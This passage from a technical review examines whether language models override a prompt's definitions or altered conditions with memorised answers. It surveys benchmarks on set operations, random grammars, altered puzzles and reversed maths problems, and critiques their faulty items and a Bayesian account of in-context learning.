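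We could still use the same games to study ignored counterexamples. We would find each round in which the result contradicted the model's current guess and check whether the model kept the guess anyway. The researchers already translate every guess into a short program to classify the tests, so a computer could do most of this work. If a model is told that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule and still answers that the last two numbers must be equal, that failure would be much closer to override.

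### Unreliable handling of small sets

Models can also get set questions wrong because they lose track of what is in the set. Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SetLexSem Challenge*, asked models for the union, intersection, difference or symmetric difference (the items in exactly one of the sets) of two sets. The models were GPT-3.5, three early Claude models, two Mistral models and Llama 3 70B, all now obsolete. Average accuracy fell from 90% when each set had two members to 54% when each had 16.

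The researchers also built "deceptive" sets by starting with two sets of related words, such as mammals in one and vehicles in the other, and swapping half the members. One resulting pair was {appearing, nan, grandpa, turnout} and {presence, gramps, appearance, granny}. The sets have no word in common, but each word in one has a closely related word in the other. Claude Haiku, the only model tested on these sets, found the right intersection 91% of the time before the swap, 50% after it, and 87% with randomly chosen words. The meanings of the words are irrelevant to the task, so the model's knowledge of them evidently interfered. But the prompt didn't redefine anything, and a model that treats "grandpa" and "gramps" as the same member hasn't reverted to a different definition of intersection.

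In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) reduced the task to its simplest form, asking whether a set of three or four listed items contained a given item. They put more than 60 million such questions to seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families, which dated from 2024 and early 2025 and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. They varied the order of the items, the wording and punctuation, and whether the question was in English or Python code.

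Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 32B. Llama 3.3 70B correctly said that a set listed as Hearts, Clubs, Spades didn't contain "East", but got the same question wrong when the order was Hearts, Spades, Clubs. In one family of 480 English wordings, there was no wording for which all seven models answered every question correctly, and a change of wording could improve one model's accuracy while reducing another's.

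Some of the errors look like the effect of a prior. The researchers removed one item from a set and asked whether the set still contained it, for example whether {Hearts, Clubs, Spades} contained "Diamonds", the missing suit. On average, models wrongly said yes to 1.16% of these questions, compared with 0.75% when the item came from an unrelated set. The gap is small, and it was absent in the two 70-billion-parameter models. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because only the first figure includes sets whose members had nothing in common.

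An error rate of 1% matters more when a question involves many lookups. To check that a ten-element set is sum-free, we have to look up 55 sums in the set (45 of two different elements and ten doubles). If a model got each lookup right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 42% of such checks. Real errors probably aren't independent, and a model that writes out its working should do better than models did in the tests by Hergert and colleagues, which required one-word answers. Still, a model that wrongly calls a set sum-free may have missed a sum rather than adopted the looser definition. A missed sum is the more likely explanation if the model's answer changes when we list the same elements in another order.

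### Inferring a rule with no familiar content

If models have trouble with unfamiliar rules in general, then in some cases where they seem to override a prompt's definition, they are actually unable to follow it. One way to check is to test them on randomly generated rules, for which they have no ready-made answer from training.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests language models on simple imaginary machines. Each machine has three states and reads a string of the letters a, b and c. Every letter moves the machine to a state, which may be the one it is already in, and each state outputs either 0 or 1. For example, one machine treats the letters as 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 1 whenever the running total is divisible by 3. In the main task, the prompt gave a model 30 letters and the machine's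 output after each of the first 29, and the model had to predict the output after the 30th.

The researchers compared 25 models with a crude program that looks for an earlier occurrence of the last five characters and copies whatever came next, trying shorter stretches if it finds no match. The program was right 93.5% of the time. Given only the examples, the best model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 88.7%. A program that checked every possible three-state machine scored 96.4%, which is about the highest score possible because the examples don't always determine the answer.

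The results changed when the prompt explained what kind of rule to look for. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models. The last column is for a prompt that described the machine as a house with three rooms, portals between them, and red or green walls.

| Model | Examples only (best prompt) | Told about the three-state machine | Told about the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 67.8 | 82.6 |
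| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 86.1 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 83.6 | 96.7 | 96.6 |

GPT-5's score rose from below the crude program's to the practical maximum, so it could work out the rule from 29 outputs once it knew what sort of rule it was. The two models without built-in reasoning did not improve. Explanations helped less reliably in a second task, where models had to complete a string so that the machine would accept it. GPT-5 scored 77.9% from examples alone, 87.5% with the house and 66.0% with the description of the machine.

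The main result resembles the improvement in the 2-4-6 task when models had a list of candidate rules. In both, examples helped more once the prompt had narrowed the possibilities. This is fairly encouraging for the sum-free question, because its definition already narrows the choice to two readings.

### Applying a long unfamiliar rule

In the random-language study, models had to infer the rule. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead stated the rules in full and gave no examples. Each prompt contains a string and a randomly generated grammar, which is a list of replacement rules, and the model must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. A tiny grammar might have rules that replace S with A B, A with C D and B with E F, and rules that replace C, D, E and F with the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. It can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The real grammars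 had up to 500 rules of each kind, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

The eight models were o3, o4-mini, three versions of GPT-4.1, two small Gemma 3 models and a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The researchers ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The best model, o3, scored 70.4% overall, and GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Several models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them were close to chance on the largest grammars.

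The GPT-4.1 models often described a sound method and used it successfully on short strings. As the strings grew longer, the models' written reasoning shifted from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features, such as string length. The reasoning also peaked in length early, at around a tenth of the limit, and then got shorter, although the correct method needs more steps for longer strings. OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning traces of o3 and o4-mini, but the length of those traces followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models started guessing too.

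These errors can't come from a familiar grammar overriding the one in the prompt, because a random grammar has no familiar version. The models instead fell back on a default answer, which varied by model. GPT-4.1 nano and mini answered yes for almost all the longest strings, while GPT-4.1 answered no for most strings regardless of length.

When a prompt redefines a term such as "sum-free", a model that fails to work through a long problem may default to the well-known answer. This can look as if the term's usual meaning had overridden the prompt's definition. We could test for this by giving the same definition to an invented word. The model should do better with the invented word if the usual meaning of "sum-free" caused the failure, and about as badly if the work was too long.

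## Tests that alter well-known problems and puzzles

Unlike tests that use random grammars, another group of tests depends on familiar material. Researchers take a famous problem that models were almost certainly trained on and change a detail so that the known answer is no longer correct. Models from 2024 and 2025 often gave the old answer anyway, sometimes even when the change had made the problem trivial. The overall frequency of this error is harder to estimate, because several of these tests contain faulty or ambiguous questions, and at least one was built from questions that models got wrong.

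### How an altered problem works

In a well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second locker, the third changes the state of every third locker, and so on. Ten lockers end up open, the ones whose numbers are perfect squares. If only the first two people walk past, the second person closes the 50 even-numbered lockers and the other 50 stay open. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* and note that Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

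The prior answer to the altered puzzle is 10 and the prompt answer is 50. The puzzle changes the conditions but doesn't redefine any words, so it is a different kind of test from the redefined sum-free question, though a related one. It has two advantages for studying override. A model that falls back on the famous version gives a recognisable wrong answer, and the altered puzzle is so easy that inability is unlikely to explain the error.

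In many tests that alter well-known problems, the change leaves the answer the same, makes the problem harder, or does both.

### Rewording combinatorics problems

In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) wrote 25 combinatorics problems in five forms each, a set they called Combi-Puzzles. They gave the problems to four models and to 35 Ukrainian pupils and undergraduates, aged 13 to 18, who had taken part in mathematics competitions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and for the top five students in each group of seven.

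| Form of the problem | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook wording | 82 | 78 |
| Formal mathematical wording | 94 | 63 |
| Irrelevant information added | 77 | 64 |
| Different, usually larger, numbers | 67 | 70 |
| Retold as a story | 70 | 74 |

GPT-4 did significantly worse on the last three forms than on the formal one, where it was unusually strong. Its score on the textbook wording did not differ significantly from its score on any other form. The students' scores did not differ significantly between forms.

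Most of these changes keep the answer the same, so the results are weak evidence about override, though some individual errors suggest it. In one story, a knight travels by one of 3 roads to a town with 7 horses to choose from, then by one of 5 roads to another town. The question is only how many ways there are to travel, and the answer is 15, but GPT-4 also multiplied by the number of horses and got 105. It failed this item on all five attempts. Textbook counting problems usually require multiplying the number of options for every choice, so a habit from training may have contributed, but GPT-4 may also have misread the question.

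Another item uses the word "set" loosely. An urn holds balls numbered 1 to 3, someone draws nine times with replacement, and the question asks how many "distinct sets of balls" are possible. The answer key gives 55, which counts the possible combinations of how often each ball comes up. A set in the strict sense ignores repetition, so a model that applied the standard meaning would have answered seven, the number of nonempty subsets of {1, 2, 3}, and been marked wrong. GPT-4 gave 55 every time, while the students counted ordered sequences and got 3⁹.

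### Puzzles made trivial

Unpuzzles, a dataset by Malek and colleagues, is a much more direct test. It pairs 97 well-known puzzles with versions that a small edit has made trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same color. They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3, and a single color would require two counts of zero, which leave the same remainder.

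The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, after which all of them are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons can all become one color. But it only repeated the argument about remainders and found that it no longer ruled out a single color, which doesn't prove that the chameleons can reach a single color.

To test whether the familiar wording causes the errors, Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with new settings. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when fans of two different teams meet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models released between 2024 and the spring of 2025. The last two columns cover only the 64 puzzles.

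| Model | Original puzzle | Made trivial | Made trivial (64) | Trivial, new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

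Every model did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the originals, by margins ranging from 13 percentage points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Four people also checked the solutions for material that belonged only to the original puzzle. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 31 of GPT-4o's solutions and 22 of o1's, the model gave a wrong answer and nearly repeated the original puzzle's solution.

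Those 22 solutions are better evidence of override than the accuracy scores. One concerns a classic question about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. The original question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is a bank teller, since adding a condition can't make a description more probable. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. o1 chose the bank teller and explained why this is "always" the correct answer to the classic question.

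The new settings support the same explanation. All nine models tested on them scored 5 to 19 points higher than on the familiar wording, although the logic was the same. If the models had been unable to solve the trivial puzzles, moving the puzzles to a football ground shouldn't have helped.

However, two choices in building the dataset exaggerate the contrast. The researchers told the people writing the trivial puzzles to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try another edit if the models got them right. For the new settings, the researchers kept a version only if the model that had rewritten it could also solve it. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on altered puzzles in general, and part of the improvement in the new settings comes from this selection. For o3, the improvement is only about three questions.

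One comparison doesn't fit the explanation based on wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, scored about the same as the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 64 originals (66% and 67%), but 17 points lower on the trivial versions and 22 points lower in the new settings. Since the new settings removed most of the resemblance to the famous puzzles, this model may have tended to overcomplicate easy questions in general.

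### Phantom recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models on them. They use "phantom recall" for a confident answer that repeats a memorised solution where it no longer fits. In one altered puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days (three years in the familiar version). A model recommended the lions, on the grounds that after three days they would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

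Six of the models were commercial ones released between October 2024 and May 2025. Three people marked their answers.

| Model | Correct out of 149 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5 |

The five small open models scored between 22% and 50% when another model did the marking. Their scores rose by only 5 to 10 points with a prompt aimed directly at their errors, which told them to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions and not to assume anything unstated.

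In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' tests, "thinking" models did better than "non-thinking" ones. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while the reverse was true of only 3. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they reason before answering, as do the models in the Gemini and Claude pairs. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model would better isolate its effect.

### Switching reasoning on

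In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several models on altered versions of well-known problems and puzzles. They call the tendency to fall back on familiar solutions "reasoning rigidity". Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics items and 80 puzzles.

Of the 84 mathematics items, 34 are based on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, and 50 on problems from MATH500, a selection of competition problems. GPT-4o mini proposed five alterations of each original problem, o4-mini filtered them, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed those that passed the filter. This process kept 84 of the 1,100 proposed items. The 80 puzzles are variations on ten classic ideas. In one puzzle, the task is to measure 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons,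 which only requires filling the 3-gallon jug.

To separate override from misreading, Jang and colleagues added a score called p-pass@1, where the first "p" stands for perception. For each attempt k, let pₖ be 1 if the model appears to have understood the conditions and 0 otherwise, and let cₖ be 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

p-pass@1 = (sum of cₖ × pₖ) / (sum of pₖ).

If a model makes 100 attempts, appears to understand the conditions in 80 and answers 40 of those 80 correctly, its p-pass@1 is 50%. The ordinary score, pass@1, counts all 100 attempts.

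The table gives both puzzle scores as percentages. Each model attempted each puzzle 16 times. The last two rows compare separate but related models, and each of the other rows compares a single model with reasoning off and on.

| Model | All attempts, reasoning off | All attempts, reasoning on | Understood only, off | Understood only, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
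| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 40.9 | 39.1 |

Reasoning roughly halved the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models, lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 20 points and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, did better than its base model when all attempts counted and slightly worse on p-pass@1. So longer reasoning greatly increased errors in some models from early 2025, but not in all.

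The results on the mathematics problems were similar. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 43.4% to 29.6% on the altered AIME problems and from 47.1% to 30.6% on the altered MATH500 problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on each set, which is within the paper's margins of error.

The p-pass@1 score is less informative than its definition suggests. GPT-4o mini decided whether a model had understood the conditions by checking whether any part of the first 15 paragraphs of the model's output resembled a step of the correct solution. A model might understand every condition and still fail this check because it chose a bad method. The judge is also given only the start of a long trace, but a short answer may fit entirely within 15 paragraphs, including the finished solution.

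o4-mini answered 29.5% of the puzzles correctly, but its p-pass@1 was 56.4%, because the judge decided that it had understood the conditions in only 40% of its attempts. o4-mini's full reasoning is hidden, so the judge probably had too little evidence to tell whether it had understood them.

The most striking result holds despite this objection. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed the judge's check in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles, but only 38% of those attempts ended in a correct answer, so the model usually went wrong after a good start.

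### What the reasoning traces contained

Jang and colleagues sorted the recurring problems in the traces into three kinds. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps generating new readings of a plain statement and may switch between them. In "input distrust", it treats a condition as a typo, mistranslation or other mistake. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

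A model can change a condition in a problem, as one did in a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the standard problem, a pair of rabbits matures and breeds, and the number of pairs follows the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning gave this answer immediately. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci numbers. In another case, the prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but the model treated this statement as a typing error.

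These cases come very close to override, because the model quotes the condition and then gives reasons to disregard it. A person who saw only the final answer couldn't tell whether the model had done this or had missed the condition.

The researchers also tried to measure how much of a trace followed the old solution. They split each trace into paragraphs and compared every paragraph with the original solution and the correct new one, using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The "contamination ratio" is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the new one.

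The p-pass@1 score changed little while the contamination ratio was below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, later parts of the trace were more contaminated than earlier ones. This fits the idea that a model starts with the stated problem and gradually shifts to the familiar one. But the ratio measures only resemblance to the familiar problem, so a paragraph that mentions the Fibonacci sequence in order to reject it might also count as contaminated.

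### Shorter reasoning and hints

If reasoning leads the models back to the familiar problem, stopping it early might help. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer. In separate runs, they told the model that the question contained no typing errors and to follow the instructions as written. They based these hints on the three kinds of problem in the traces. The table gives the percentage of all attempts that were correct.

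| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no hint | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Low limit (2,000 tokens) | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Medium limit (6,000 or 4,000) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| High limit (10,000 or 6,000) | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Hint 1 | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Hint 2 | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
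| Hint 3 | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

The tightest limit raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems by 22 points but lowered it on the originals by 44, so it is a poor choice when you don't know in advance which kind of problem the model will face.

Hints helped more than Jang and colleagues suggest. The first hint gained 13 and 10 points on the two altered sets with no loss on the originals. Jang and colleagues stress that the model kept falling back on familiar patterns and that some hints lowered scores on the originals, but the largest loss from any hint was 3 points, well within the margin of error. Telling the model plainly that the unusual condition is intentional seems to have removed a substantial part of the problem, though most answers were still wrong.

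Shorter reasoning didn't help every model either. When the researchers raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5%. On the altered AIME problems, its accuracy was 19.1% at low effort, 25.0% at medium and 22.8% at high. The paper's main comparison uses the low-effort figures for these problems, which makes o4-mini look worse than it would have at high effort.

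Jang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes models rigid, but acknowledge that they did not identify which part of it would be responsible. Their comparison of smaller models gives mixed evidence. Sky-T1, a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, answered 52.2% of the altered AIME problems correctly, compared with 45.8% for its base model. On p-pass@1, however, Sky-T1 scored lower than the base model, 56.6% to 59.1%. Both differences are small for a set of 34 questions.

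### Returning to the original answer

In *REVERSEMATH* (May 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues counted how many wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem, which *ReasoningTrap*'s accuracy scores don't record. Their method hides one of a problem's numbers, supplies the original answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. For example, "A box has 3 rows of 4 eggs. How many eggs are there?" becomes "A box of 12 eggs has 3 equal rows. How many eggs are in each row?" The answer changes from 12 to 4. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the problems, then solved them to check that each had a single answer that matched the hidden number.

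Researchers tested 20 open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on reversed versions of six sets of problems. Reversal lowered some scores and raised others. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 74.9% to 61.9% on AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense, while Gemma 3 27B's rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on problems from AIME 2025.

Zhao and colleagues call it "answer anchoring" when a model gives the original answer to a reversed problem. In one example, the original answer was 20 and the correct new answer was −1. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and replaced the result with "100-|-1|=20". That expression actually equals 99, and no valid step leads to 20, so the model evidently produced 20 because it was already biased toward that answer.

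The reversed problem states the original answer as a known fact, so 20 was in the prompt and the model need not have recalled it from training. A model that can't solve the problem may copy a prominent number from the prompt, much as a weak model could score well on Redefine by repeating the new value. The correct answer was also odd for a question about length, which may have made the model less likely to give it.

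Anchoring was rare. Across the six sets, between 0.2% and 2.9% of answers to the reversed problems matched the original answer. The rate was 5.7% on grade-school problems when a cruder method left the original question in the prompt next to the new one, but some of those models may have answered the original question instead.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in their original form but failed when reversed. The original answer appeared in 0.7% to 3.7% of these failures, depending on the benchmark and language. When a model failed a reversed AIME problem, most other models tended to fail it too, which suggests that these problems were just hard. The original answer appeared less often on newer benchmarks, as we would expect if memorisation played a part. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the kinds of numbers used as answers, and Zhao and colleagues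 call their evidence about memorisation suggestive, not conclusive.

This qualifies the puzzle results, because models seldom give the original answer when a problem is merely reversed. They seem much more likely to do so when the new text closely resembles a famous puzzle.

### A reversed Monty Hall problem

Avena, Bet and Busoni's *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (June 2026) includes the newest models in this group of studies. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without reasoning, and asked every question four times. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. Reasoning generally helped, and ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning had the best result on the counterintuitive set, at 84%.

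One of the counterintuitive items reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door that has no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three.

In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep. The contestant wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal for it. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if both unchosen doors hide sheep. The door reveals the ordinary sheep.

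In 600 such games, the contestant picks the valuable sheep about 200 times, and the host then has to reveal the ordinary one. In another 200, the contestant picks the car, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep in about half of them. In the last 200, the contestant picks the ordinary sheep, so the host reveals the valuable one, which didn't happen here. That leaves 300 games, and the valuable sheep is behind the contestant's own door in 200 of them, so staying wins two times out of three.

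Avena and colleagues report that several models answered "switch", but don't say how many. They suggest that a memorised pattern may have overridden the reasoning the problem required. This is plausible, since "switch" is the famous answer. But the question has only three possible answers and requires careful conditional probability, so a model could also choose "switch" by miscalculating. A version with the same probabilities but no doors, host or car would help to distinguish these explanations.

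Avena and colleagues did use such disguises elsewhere. Models were almost perfect on most classic paradoxes in their usual form, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when a new story hid the same structure. Familiar wording therefore helps models when the known answer is still correct. GPT-6-astra, which made almost no errors on Redefine in November 2026, may well do better on the reversed Monty Hall problem than the models tested in June.

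### Faulty items, difficulty and chance

Some questions in these tests trick models because they are badly written. In one *PHANTOM RECALL* puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability that two of them collide. The expected answer is 0, because all the ants walk the same way. Models answered 3/4, which is right if each ant picks a direction at random. A person might also take the odd phrase for a mistake, and a model that does so may be making a reasonable guess about what the user meant.

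In another of its puzzles, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected explanation is that the dog is bald. Under the marking rules, "the river is frozen" is wrong even if it is plausible, because it differs from the expected answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended puzzles to narrow the possible answers. Their version of this one asks which of the two explanations is more likely.

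*ReasoningTrap* has a more serious problem. Its paper prints six of the altered mathematics items in full, and three of them are faulty:

- One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and gives 3 and −1 as the answer. But x = −1 makes the left side 0/0, so 3 is the only solution.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters are the numbers 1 to 9 in some order and a to f are six consecutive numbers. The stated answer is 1/36. However, 2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6 = 6, and dividing by 7 × 8 × 9 gives 1/84.
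- The last asks for the least value of a + b when a is fixed by an equation and b only has to be greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be closer to 1.

Such errors affect some models more than others. A careful solver that rejects x = −1, or finds 1/84, gets no credit, while a hastier one may reproduce the official answer. Some of the apparent harm from reasoning on the mathematics items could therefore come from correct answers being marked wrong. This is less of a problem for the puzzles because their answers are usually obvious. Qwen3-32B also answered the same puzzles with reasoning on and off, so bad items alone can't explain a fall of 30 points, although a longer trace does give a model more opportunity to overanalyze odd wording.

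The objection that altered problems are simply harder is weaker for the puzzle studies than for the others. Larger numbers in Combi-Puzzles made the calculations harder, and some reversed problems in *REVERSEMATH* were harder than their originals. But measuring 3 gallons with a 3-gallon jug takes no difficult arithmetic. Unpuzzles also includes versions of the trivial puzzles in new settings. These require the same reasoning, and every model did better on them.

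All of these studies use small tests, so chance could explain some of their results. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known earlier study, turned grade-school word problems into templates, changed the names and numbers, and reported that models became less accurate. A re-analysis in May 2026 found that many of the reported drops were not statistically significant. The larger effects in the studies here are less likely to be due to chance. On Unpuzzles, o3 had a gap of 13 points, solving about 85 of the originals and 72 of the trivial versions, and the other models had gaps at least twice as large.

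*ReasoningTrap*'s 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so they are a smaller sample than they seem. If a model reverts to the familiar solution whenever a puzzle resembles the Tower of Hanoi, it may fail about eight items for one reason. Qwen3-32B's loss of 30 points is equivalent to 24 puzzles, or roughly three of the ten ideas. Repeating each puzzle 16 times makes the score for those puzzles more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would handle puzzles based on other ideas.

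## Why a prior can outweigh a counterexample

In a proof, one counterexample refutes a claim, but someone reading a prompt can also suppose that the counterexample is a mistake. If the familiar reading was very probable to begin with, it can still be the more probable one after the counterexample. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise, though it is less clear how well the rule describes language models.

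### The odds after each example

Suppose a prompt doesn't define "sum-free" but labels {2, 4, 5} as sum-free. The label fits the looser reading, which counts only sums of two different elements, but not the standard one. Let the odds be the probability of the standard reading divided by the probability of the looser one. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of this label under the standard reading) / (chance of this label under the looser reading).

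If labels are never wrong, this label can't appear under the standard reading. One example that distinguishes the two readings therefore reduces the odds of the standard reading to zero, however high they were.

Suppose each label has probability e of being a misprint. The label on {2, 4, 5} then has probability e under the standard reading and 1 − e under the looser one. Each example like this one multiplies the odds in favor of the standard reading by e/(1 − e), which is close to e when e is small. The table uses invented numbers, with starting odds of 1000 to 1 for the standard reading and e = 0.05.

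| Discriminating examples | Odds for the standard reading | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

(The exact factor, 0.0526, would make the last odds about 1 to 7.) With these numbers, a careful reader should still prefer the standard reading after two counterexamples and abandon it after the third. If only one label in 1,000 were a misprint, one counterexample would bring the odds to about even. An uninformative example such as {1, 4, 6} multiplies the odds by 1, so a hundred of them would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1.

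The calculation assumes that misprints are independent, but they may not be. If there is a 1% chance that the author copied every label from a list made for another definition, the odds can never fall below 10 to 1, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. The possibility of such a shared error may be one reason models in the flipped-label tests stayed less certain than usual even when examples filled the prompt.

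### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something close to this calculation. On their account, each training document follows a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a short biography: name, nationality, occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the next words well. It can then do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it infers that nationalities follow names and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In symbols,

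p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts.

Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, if each example separates the right concept clearly enough from the others. A wrong concept's weight relative to the right one contains the factor exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Because r is negative, the factor shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the misprint example, r is the natural logarithm of 0.05, or about −3. Three examples give exp(−9), about 1/8,000, which changes the odds for the wrong concept from 1000 to 1 to 1 to 8.

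The proof requires the prompt's concept to be among those in the training data. Xie and colleagues tested this by training small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. The models learned from prompt examples of those five concepts but not of new ones. In Bayesian terms, a reading that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A model could therefore favor the standard meaning over a prompt's definition because that definition is rare in the training data or absent from it. The looser definition of "sum-free" is probably rare rather than absent, since mathematicians use it.

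Two findings count against this account. Exact Bayesian inference ignores the order of independent examples, yet reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of these small models by 10 to 40%. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran a stricter test of a related requirement, the martingale property. For example, a model might see the results for 50 patients in a drug trial and then invent results for the next 49. Its predictions for patient 100, averaged over many such inventions, should equal its prediction for patient 51, because invented results add no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this property in some settings, and their predictions drifted as the invented sequences grew longer. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

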